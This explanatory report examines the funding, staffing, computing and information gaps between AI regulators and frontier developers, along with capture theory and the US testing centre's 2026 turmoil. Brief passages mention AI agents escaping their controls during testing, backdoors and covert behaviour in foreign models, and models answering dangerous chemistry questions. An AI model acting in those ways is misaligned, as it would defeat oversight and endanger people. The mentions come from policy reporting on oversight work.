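# The resource gap between AI regulators and the firms they oversee

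## What the resource gap is and how it could weaken regulation

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence mostly through small, recently created public bodies. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, and the European Union has the European Commission's AI Office, which applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable of these models. The term "resource gap" means that these companies have much more money than the public bodies, employ more of the relevant specialists and pay them better.

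Regulatory capacity means the money, skilled staff, computing power, information and legal authority that a public body can use to oversee firms. It is not unusual for a regulator to have less capacity than the firms it oversees, and the shortage does not prove that regulation fails. Its effect depends largely on which resource is short and what the regulator needs it for.

### Five kinds of gap

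The funding gap is the easiest to see, because agencies publish their budgets. An agency's budget limits how many people it can hire, how much outside testing it can buy and how many court cases it can afford to fight.

An agency with a comfortable budget may still have few technical staff who can design and run an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Lawyers and administrators may fill most of its posts, or hiring may take a year. Pay is often the obstacle, because government pay scales usually have a ceiling. Extra money may let the agency hire five junior engineers but not one senior researcher who knows where to look for problems. The gap between government and industry pay also affects which staff leave and when.

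Regulators need computing power because a serious evaluation may run a model thousands of times on hard tasks. This takes far less computing than training the model, though it can still take more than a small agency owns. The agency could run the test on the developer's machines, but the developer would then control some of the equipment used to test its model.

The last gap is in information about the models, such as what went into the training data, what the company's internal tests found, which versions it has not released, and what has gone wrong in use. Whatever its budget, an agency needs either the legal power to demand this information or the company's consent to get it. Even with that power, an agency with too few engineers may not get the information, because nobody on its staff may know which documents to ask for.

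### Which comparison is fair

People usually express the gap as a company's total spending divided by an agency's budget. The ratio is dramatic but mostly irrelevant to how much money the agency needs, because the cost of inspection depends on how many things there are to check and how hard each check is, and only loosely on the cost of what is being inspected. A fire inspector, for example, does not need €200 million to inspect a €200 million hospital.

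The size of the gap depends heavily on which spending is compared. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends €10 billion a year and its regulator has €50 million, a ratio of 200 to 1. But most of the developer's money goes on chips, data centres, and building and selling products. If it spends €100 million on safety testing and compliance, the ratio for comparable work is 2 to 1. If the regulator oversees ten such developers, it has €5 million for each, and the ratio rises to 20 to 1, which is still large but a tenth of the first ratio.

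The same logic applies to the other resources. For staff, the fair comparison is between the people on each side who run evaluations. For pay, it is between what each side offers for the same job. For computing, it is between what the agency can use and what the developer uses in its own tests before release. A regulator may not need parity even on these measures, because it can require the firm to do the testing and then repeat a sample, much as a financial auditor checks only some transactions.

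Total spending still matters in two ways. A rich company can outbid the agency for staff and outlast it in court. A larger business may also gain more from breaking a rule, which could make it harder to deter.

### Capture, deference and weak enforcement

A resource gap could lead to at least three different failures, which call for different evidence. Critics of regulation tend to use "capture" for anything that goes wrong in an industry's favour.

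In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce. Stigler listed four things it may seek: direct subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing. Industries often prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because new entrants would share the subsidy. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

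Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a commentary on Stigler's article that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". In the article, industries get what they want through political power, and a regulator's lack of skill is not central. If capture works that way, a bigger budget and better engineers would not stop it, and might only help the agency serve the industry more efficiently.

Stigler's method of proof was less rigorous than his theory. He held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. His 1971 article, for example, used a regression to study state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks competed less with trains because railway hauls were longer. This pattern is consistent with farmers and railways influencing the limits.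 But almost any rule makes some people richer and others poorer, so a researcher who looks for a group that gained will almost always find one.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, make this objection and propose a stricter standard. They define capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone claiming capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that could in principle be shown to be wrong, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also give evidence that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift, because showing that it had a motive or benefited is not enough.

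The standard has already changed how some famous cases are interpreted. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, then the American broadcasting regulator, declined to widen the band of frequencies for radio stations. Later economists took this as a favour to existing broadcasters, who would have faced more competition on a wider band. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, that David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found that every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

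Carpenter and Moss accept that a test this strict may miss real cases, because companies do not usually write down an intention to subvert the public interest. They thought false diagnoses were the more common error in the research of their day, but that may not hold for a young field in which so much contact between officials and companies is private.

Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture, which leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, which does not. Suppose a rule brings €100 million in benefits and costs €40 million, for a net gain of €60 million. If industry influence destroys €30 million of that value, the capture is weak. If it destroys €70 million, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off scrapping the rule or starting again. Capture can also loosen rules or leave them unenforced, rather than produce more regulation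 as Stigler expected. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. An industry that successfully lobbied to keep its regulator short of money, against the public interest, would fit this description, though a small budget alone would not prove capture.

Deference is a different failure, in which the regulator accepts a firm's own tests, data or risk estimates without checking them independently. It can happen without bad intent on either side. To show deference, a researcher would check whether agency staff reran any of the firm's tests and whether they had the model, data and time to do so. To show that deference caused harm, the researcher would also need to find that the firm's figures were wrong in the firm's favour and that a regulator who checked them would have decided differently.

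Weak enforcement means that a regulator investigates too few suspected breaches, or penalises them too lightly, to make firms comply. This can happen even when the regulator's officials are hostile to the industry. A low number of fines is poor evidence of weak enforcement, because a regulator that every firm obeys also issues few fines. An independent count of breaches, such as one from audits or accidents, would be better evidence because it could be compared with the number the regulator caught. Evidence that firms changed their conduct after the regulator's staffing changed for unrelated reasons would be better still.

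### McCarty's model of a complex industry

The most explicit account of how a shortage of expertise could skew policy is *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty's chapter in the Carpenter and Moss volume. It starts from the debate after the financial crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks and restrict their products. Opponents thought this would be futile or harmful. A middle group wanted to leave the industry's structure alone and give regulators more capacity and power, and the Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform law, broadly took this approach. McCarty's model bears on whether it can work when the industry understands its business much better than the state does.

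A later article by McCarty, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), describes three actors: a legislature, an agency and a firm (or a whole industry).

1. The legislature decides whether to give the agency power to regulate the firm.
2. The firm knows far more than the agency about what different policies would do. This is what McCarty means by a complex domain.
3. The firm decides how much to invest in regulating itself.
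4. The agency monitors those efforts, and has no other way to learn about the policy environment.

Two results follow. As policy becomes more complex, outcomes move closer to those the firm prefers. The firm also invests less in self-regulation when the agency wants a different outcome, because it fears the agency will use what the firm learns from that investment to impose a rule the firm dislikes.

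McCarty defends the assumption, which may look extreme, that a financial regulator cannot find its own experts. As Carpenter, Moss and Stinnett summarise the argument in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, the industry pays experts a substantial premium, and many of them trained in schools that already lean towards the industry's point of view. The pay gap therefore widens the information gap between the regulator and the firms it oversees.

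A toy calculation, much simpler than McCarty's model, shows why complexity helps the firm. Put the possible results of a safety rule on a scale, with the agency's preferred result at 0 and the firm's at 6. The firm offers a package of safeguards that it has tested, with a known result at some distance *d* from 0. The agency can accept the package or write its own rule, but it does not know enough to adjust the package. Its own rule would land on 0 on average, and would often miss, because the staff do not fully understand the technology. Count losses as the square of the distance from 0, a common convention in such models, and call the average squared miss *V*. The agency then does better to accept the firm's package whenever

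*d*² < *V*.

The firm can therefore push the result almost as far as the square root of *V*. If *V* is 4, it gets about 2. If the technology is harder to understand and *V* is 25, it gets about 5, and if *V* is above 36, it gets everything it wants. Technical staff help the agency by reducing *V*. Engineers who cut it from 25 to 9 bring the result back from about 5 to about 3, without any new legal power. McCarty's second finding applies when the agency can adjust the package. The agency would then use the firm's own tests to move the result to 0, and a firm that expected this would run fewer tests.

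In McCarty's chapter, nobody is corrupt and the agency does the best it can for the public at each step, but it still ends up near the firm's position. Moss and Carpenter therefore use the chapter to warn against inferring capture from outcomes. They add that such an outcome may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. By their test, the case would be different if the firm had deliberately kept the agency ignorant, for example by withholding test results, because there would then be evidence of action and intent.

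It is unclear how widely the model applies. Moss and Carpenter note that it covers only one kind of complexity, and they cite American drug regulation as a complex field where the information that regulation produces overcomes the problem. The model's crucial assumption is that the firm is the only source of knowledge, so it applies less to a public body that can test AI models itself or consult experts who do not depend on the industry.

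In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, Hakenes and Schnabel model banks that search for arguments against tighter regulation. Weak banks, which most need strict treatment, have more trouble finding good arguments, but a sophisticated bank can produce one that the regulator does not understand. The regulator fears that admitting this would harm its reputation, so it approves weak banks that it should have restrained. This regulator hides its dependence on the firm, whereas McCarty's agency knows that it is dependent. Such deference would therefore be hard to detect from the official record, where it would look like agreement.

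Firms can also influence regulators without difficult arguments, through shared identity, status and relationships. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. When officials cannot judge a proposal on its merits, they rely on their opinion of the people who bring it. Kwak claims, as quoted by Carpenter, Moss and Stinnett, that this influence grows as an issue becomes more complex and as the agency has less capacity to devote to it.

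### What people close to AI policy report

For AI itself, the evidence is mostly testimony. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials attend to, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, management of information in 9, and cultural capture through the industry's status and influence over the media in 7 each. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

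Counting how many informants raised each channel does not measure how far any channel moved a policy, and 17 informants on one country's politics cannot settle that. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study offers plausible mechanisms and some testimony about what companies do, but does not demonstrate a shift away from the public interest. The two most common answers, agenda-setting and advocacy, could also influence a well-staffed agency. The management of information is the channel closest to McCarty's model.

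Later work has added more argument than measurement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make regulatory capture more likely, and finds all three in AI. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. The article treats this as a reason for caution about hurried legislation. It could equally be a reason to pay for independent expertise before legislating.

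*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at a more public channel, the comments through which outsiders give regulators evidence. Earlier research suggests that industry need not dominate this channel. Carpenter, Moss and Stinnett describe a study of the US Department of Transportation in which Susan Webb Yackee found that business influence was prevalent but did not amount to capture. State transport officials, who had their own technical data, served as a counterweight. AI regulators would need a similar group that knows the models well and has no stake in selling them.

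### When a fine deters

Expertise helps a regulator write good rules and judge what firms submit. Enforcement, the work of investigating suspected breaches and imposing penalties or orders, has an arithmetic of its own. In the simplest economic account, a firm complies when

*p* × *F* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises a breach, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what the firm gains from the breach. A legislature can set *F* at a stroke. Raising *p* takes staff.

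Take an invented regulator that can fine a firm €600 million, oversees 30 firms and completes 2 investigations a year. If it picks firms at random and always finds the breach, a firm that breaks the rules faces a 2 in 30 chance of a fine that year. The expected penalty is about €40 million, a fifteenth of the figure in the statute. Any breach worth more than that pays. The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions:

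| Assumption | Chance of a fine in a year | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 random investigations among 30 firms | 2 in 30 | €40 million |
| The same, but half of investigations miss the breach | 1 in 30 | €20 million |
| 5 random investigations, none of which misses | 5 in 30 | €100 million |
| 2 investigations, aimed only at the 5 firms in breach | 2 in 5 | €240 million |

Better information increases deterrence more here than extra investigations do. A regulator that knows where to look gets six times the deterrence from the same two cases, which is an argument for funding whistleblower channels, incident reporting and technical staff before more case teams. Higher fines could also make up for a low chance of detection. With two random investigations, the fine would have to be €1.5 billion for the expected penalty to reach €100 million. But legislatures cap fines, as the EU does in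 its AI Act, and courts may resist a very large penalty for a breach that many others committed unpunished.

The formula omits some factors that strengthen deterrence and others that weaken it. Publicity, customer lawsuits and an order to withdraw a product can cost a company more than the fine, and many firms obey rules without making this calculation. But a fine paid after six years of appeals deters less than one paid now. A company with a large legal budget can also prolong every case. When a regulator's few investigators are busy in court, they complete fewer investigations the next year, which lowers *p* for every other firm as well.

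*g* is the hardest quantity to estimate. If a developer skips a required test and so releases a model three months before its rival, it may gain far more than €40 million, or nothing. The regulator would need the developer's own forecasts to know which.

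## What frontier AI developers spend on computing, staff and lobbying

Anthropic made its accounts public on October 26, 2026, when it filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Until then, outsiders knew the finances of the leading private developers mostly from leaks and investor presentations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its later amendments are now the most direct source on what a frontier developer spends. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so the public still learns its figures from the press.

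The figures below vary in quality, so each has a label. "Audited" figures come from accounts that an outside auditor has checked. "Company-stated" figures come from the company and have not been audited. "Reported" figures come from journalists, who got them from documents or from people who knew. "Estimated" figures are calculated from the others.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's interim accounts are unaudited, so its 2026 figures are the company's own statements. They are still more trustworthy than a slide from an investor meeting, because American law makes a company liable to investors for false statements in a registration statement.

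### Revenue and computing

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.

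Computing is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is a little over half of its operating expenses for the period (estimated). The total does not separate spending on research from spending on answering customers' requests. Anthropic has also signed leases and purchase commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Rijo reports that these commitments span about two decades, so their total is not comparable with an agency's annual budget.

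The best full-year figures for OpenAI come from its audited 2025 accounts, which Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). OpenAI spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). A Chinese-language breakdown of the same accounts lists $10.59 billion of research and development payments to Microsoft (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*). Most of that probably bought cloud computing, in which case computing took more than half of OpenAI's research budget.

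OpenAI's spending has since risen sharply. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives a reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and a reported adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. These figures imply costs of about $20.9 billion in three months, excluding pay in shares. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

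Net losses are a poor guide to spending at either company. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes it had issued to investors, rather than spending on chips or staff.

Google DeepMind's spending is harder to measure because its parent, Alphabet, does not report the unit's costs separately. Alphabet's audited revenue for 2025 was a little over $400 billion and its capital spending was about $91 billion, but both totals include search, advertising, cloud services and other businesses. Meta's capital spending of about $72 billion that year also covers more than AI. Both companies can clearly afford whatever safety testing they choose to do, but their accounts do not show how much that is.

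### What the staff cost

Anthropic said it had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its third-quarter pay bill, including shares, was $1.7 billion, which Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates as $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year.

This is an average over everyone, from research scientists to lawyers and sales staff, and a few very large packages pull it up. The typical engineer may well cost less. Pay in shares also explains much of the total, and a rough calculation can separate it from the rest:

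1. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. It leaves out share-based pay and the charitable charge.
2. With both included, the company made an operating loss of about $0.6 billion, so together they came to about $3.1 billion.
3. The charitable charge was $2.0 billion, which leaves about $1.1 billion for share-based pay.

On that estimate, shares make up about two-thirds of Anthropic's pay bill. The average employee costs the company about $450,000 a year in salary and benefits and about $830,000 in shares. The profit margin is rounded, so the $830,000 figure could be wrong by $50,000 or more.

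OpenAI's share-based pay rose to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (reported), according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. The company's headcount that quarter is less certain, but the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that it had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If headcount was within that range, share-based pay was running at $1.3 million to $2.3 million a year per employee (estimated).

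Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. Such headline-making offers matter little to a regulator, because it needs people who can design and run a good evaluation, not the handful who receive those offers. The regulator competes for these people with ordinary technical jobs at developers, which pay several hundred thousand dollars in cash and often more than that in shares.

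### Why a public body cannot match shares

Companies usually hand over share grants in instalments across several years, so an employee who leaves early gives up the remaining instalments and any later rise in their value. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and at about $1.5 trillion at its November listing price of $83 a share (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares ended their first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). If one ignores the new shares issued between May and the listing, a grant worth $400,000 in May was worth about $620,000 at the listing price and $730,000 at the end of that first day.

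The company needs no cash for stock compensation because it issues new shares, and existing investors bear the cost by owning a slightly smaller part of the company. A public body has no shares to issue, so it would have to fund the whole amount from its annual budget. Hiring 100 people at Anthropic's average total cost would take $128 million a year, while matching only the salary and benefits would take about $45 million.

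Conflict-of-interest rules widen the gap. American federal law, for example, generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. An engineer who leaves a developer for a regulator may therefore have to sell any shares already received, in addition to forfeiting those not yet received. Otherwise, the engineer would have to stay away from cases involving the former employer, where their knowledge would be most useful.

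Share wealth can also help public bodies recruit. Anthropic's listing gave its staff a public market for their shares, and someone who has already made several million dollars can afford to work for a government salary, as some will want to. But agencies that pay below market rates usually rely on a sense of public purpose to attract staff, and Anthropic recruits on a similar appeal. It told investors that morale could suffer and staff could leave if employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, came to feel that it was not living up to its values.

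### Safety staff and safety computing

Developers do not regularly publish how many people or how much computing they devote to safety research, evaluations and compliance, though a fair comparison with a regulator requires those figures. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 group its costs into broad categories such as research and development or sales and marketing, so outsiders cannot tell how much it spent on safety researchers' salaries or on running evaluations.

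In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received that share. Outsiders could not have checked the promise against published accounts.

A published figure for safety spending would also need a definition of safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the model easier to sell to a bank. A developer could double its reported safety spending by reclassifying such work as safety.

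Compliance work is also hard to measure, but one figure suggests its scale. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of the year. The number of employees who look for such customers is not public.

Until developers disclose more about their spending on safety, evaluations and compliance, outsiders can only estimate it as a share of the totals. One per cent of Anthropic's staff is 53 people, who would cost about $68 million a year at the average rate. One per cent of its computing expense in the first half of 2026 is $89 million. If 2 per cent of employees worked on safety, evaluations and compliance, the company would have about 106 people in those roles, and at 10 per cent it would have 530. The true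 share could lie outside that range, and this uncertainty matters more to a comparison with a regulator than any doubt about Anthropic's revenue.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, although it would accept evaluators embedded in the company. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic spends, because it rests on the tone of a document written to sell shares, in which a company has good reason to reassure investors about costs.

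Headcount may become a worse measure of this work. Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI systems take over much of the research work, 50 people with plenty of computing could run more evaluations than 500 without it. A regulator that had won funding for new staff but not for computing would then have spent it on the less useful resource.

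### Lobbying and campaign money

Developers spend far less on lobbying than on computing or staff. In federally required disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000, respectively, the year before. Anthropic's total was roughly what it spends in a year on two or three average employees. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, disclosed about $26 million for 2025.

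Much more money has gone into elections, often from investors and executives rather than from the developers. The largest early effort was Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, an American campaign committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. The network wants a single national framework for AI rather than differing state laws. It reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. Meta set up its own campaign groups for state races, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was putting $65 million into them.

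On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These totals all date from early in the campaign and exclude anything the groups raised later in 2026.

A donation in favour of regulation may still serve the donor's interests. One test, based on Stigler's theory, is whether the rules would burden new entrants more than the donor. Money spent against state laws meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture only if it shifted policy against the public interest.

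The November 2026 results alone cannot show such a shift, because campaign groups choose their races. A group that backs safe incumbents will have many winners even if its advertisements had no effect, while advertisements in hard races may change many votes without changing who wins. A better test would compare similar races with and without the money, then look at how the winners vote on AI bills. A group can also influence legislators it never advertises against, if they change their position to avoid being targeted.

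### Reference figures

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion (company-stated) | $10 billion (reported) |
| Operating costs including share-based pay, third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion (company-stated) | About $23.5 billion (estimated) |
| Computing | $8.9 billion, first half of 2026, all uses (company-stated) | $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft for research and development, 2025, probably mostly computing (audited, leaked) |
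| Employees | 5,300, September 2026 (company-stated) | About 4,500, March 2026 (reported) |
| Average annual cost per employee, including shares | $1.28 million (estimated) | $1.3–2.3 million in shares alone (estimated) |
| Average annual salary and benefits | About $450,000 (estimated) | No published figure |
| Staff and computing for safety, evaluations and compliance | No published figure; each 1% of staff is 53 people | No published figure; each 1% of staff is about 45 people |
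| Federal lobbying, 2025 | About $3 million (company-stated) | About $3 million (company-stated) |

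## The United States: a small testing centre and general law enforcers

No American federal agency licenses frontier AI models. A small centre inside the Commerce Department tests them, but it cannot fine anyone or make a developer hand over a model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), California and New York have legal powers over developers, but they have few people who could run such tests.

### Three names in three years

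The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research. The centre's priorities included voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy.

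President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The centre therefore took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follow those of 2025, with the new term put in.

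Those duties include unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models for back doors and other covert behaviour. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That task is awkward for a tester, because a damaging finding about an American model could help a foreign regulator argue for stricter rules. The mandate is not evidence of capture, since an elected administration chose it openly, and by Carpenter and Moss's standard a critic would still have to show that companies brought the change about.

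Nothing on the list involves licensing a model, ordering a company to withdraw one or imposing a penalty. The centre's guidance is also voluntary. In October 2026 it joined two federal security agencies in publishing ten practices for companies whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026). The ninth is to notify the government, but a company that ignores it breaks no federal rule.

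### What $10 million buys

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about an eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart. The money has not grown with the industry, as the institute's initial budget was also $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki and a weaker source.

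NIST gives no headcount on the centre's page, but the budget sets a rough limit. Most federal salaries, including those at NIST, stop at $197,200 in 2026. NIST has its own system of broad pay bands, which gives managers some freedom over starting salaries, but the ceiling still applies except in a few specially approved posts. Adding two-fifths for benefits and overheads brings the cost of an engineer at the ceiling to about $275,000 a year. These are the staff numbers that different budgets would then support (all estimated):

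| Annual budget | If all of it goes on staff | If half goes on computing and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 allocation) | 36 people | 18 people |
| $20 million (House bill) | 73 people | 36 people |
| $100 million (withdrawn amendment) | 364 people | 182 people |

The centre could hire more people if they were junior, or borrow staff from universities and other agencies. Even so, one per cent of Anthropic's workforce costs nearly seven times the centre's whole allocation. Excluding shares, the average Anthropic employee costs about $450,000 a year, compared with $275,000 for a federal engineer at the pay ceiling.

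The centre's budget also has to cover several developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give the US government early access to unreleased models. If the centre split its budget equally across these five companies, it could spend $2 million on each and would have nothing left for foreign models or writing guidance.

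The centre's work listed by NIST includes an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, joint work with the British institute, and an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI. In November the centre published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

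Scale AI, a private company that sells data and testing services, supplies some of the missing capacity. It signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, and their first joint benchmark, or standardised test, appeared in October 2026. The benchmark has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran it on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it.

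According to Scale's head of policy, the government chose chemistry as the subject and brought expertise on risk, while Scale brought the capacity to build good tests. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory may contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay its partner, so the centre got a test it might not have been able to buy. It also came to depend on a firm with its own interests. Meta, whose models such a test would cover, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Meta's stake does not make the benchmark biased, and keeping the questions private should make it harder for any developer to train for them. But the centre needs enough chemists and engineers of its own to notice if a test is weak.

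### Money and political direction in 2026

The centre had a turbulent year, and its critics have reasonable complaints about both its funding and its independence. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to ask whether a larger budget would have prevented each event.

The administration hired a director for the centre in April and dismissed that person within days. Low pay may deter candidates, but it cannot explain that dismissal. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent one within weeks. According to ABC News, they still had not done so in early November. Low pay might have contributed to the delay, since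 most people who could lead the centre would earn more elsewhere, but there is no direct evidence either way.

The halt in publishing is a clearer case, because a shortage of money is unlikely to explain it. In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relays this from the Wall Street Journal, which cited several unnamed sources. Writing up a finished evaluation costs little compared with running it, and the centre went on running them. NIST lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, after the reported instruction.

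That assessment also suggests that the halt was selective. If the centre can publish on a Chinese model but not on the leading American ones, customers and legislators lose the independent findings they most need. Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack could help an attacker. That risk is a stronger reason for withholding details than for withholding every result. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped.

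The centre's ties to the White House then grew closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, a looser arrangement than a transfer.

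Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the move could raise the centre's standing and perhaps bring it money. The second view is plausible because a centre three levels down in the Commerce Department has little say in budget negotiations, while the White House writes the president's budget request and can press other agencies to lend staff and computing. But Congress decides appropriations, and the allocation was still $10 million when the ABC News story appeared in November, though a month is too short to judge. The White House could also more easily take away extra money that came through it, so the centre could become less independent even as its funding grew.

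Two other episodes point towards political control of testing. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration has also withheld its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it finalised in August but had not released a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Around the end of October it declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement it had made with a non-profit after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell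 which tests a developer has agreed to or what happens if a model does badly.

Most of these events would probably have happened even if the centre had ten times the money. On the evidence so far, they do not amount to regulatory capture, because nobody has shown that developers asked for them. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

OpenAI's reasons may be self-interested. A respected federal tester could reassure customers and weaken the case for fifty different state regimes. A developer also risks less by strengthening the centre, which cannot penalise anyone, than by strengthening a body that can. But an industry that wanted to weaken its overseer by depriving it of resources would not lobby this way, so the call counts against the simplest account of corrosive capture, at least for OpenAI.

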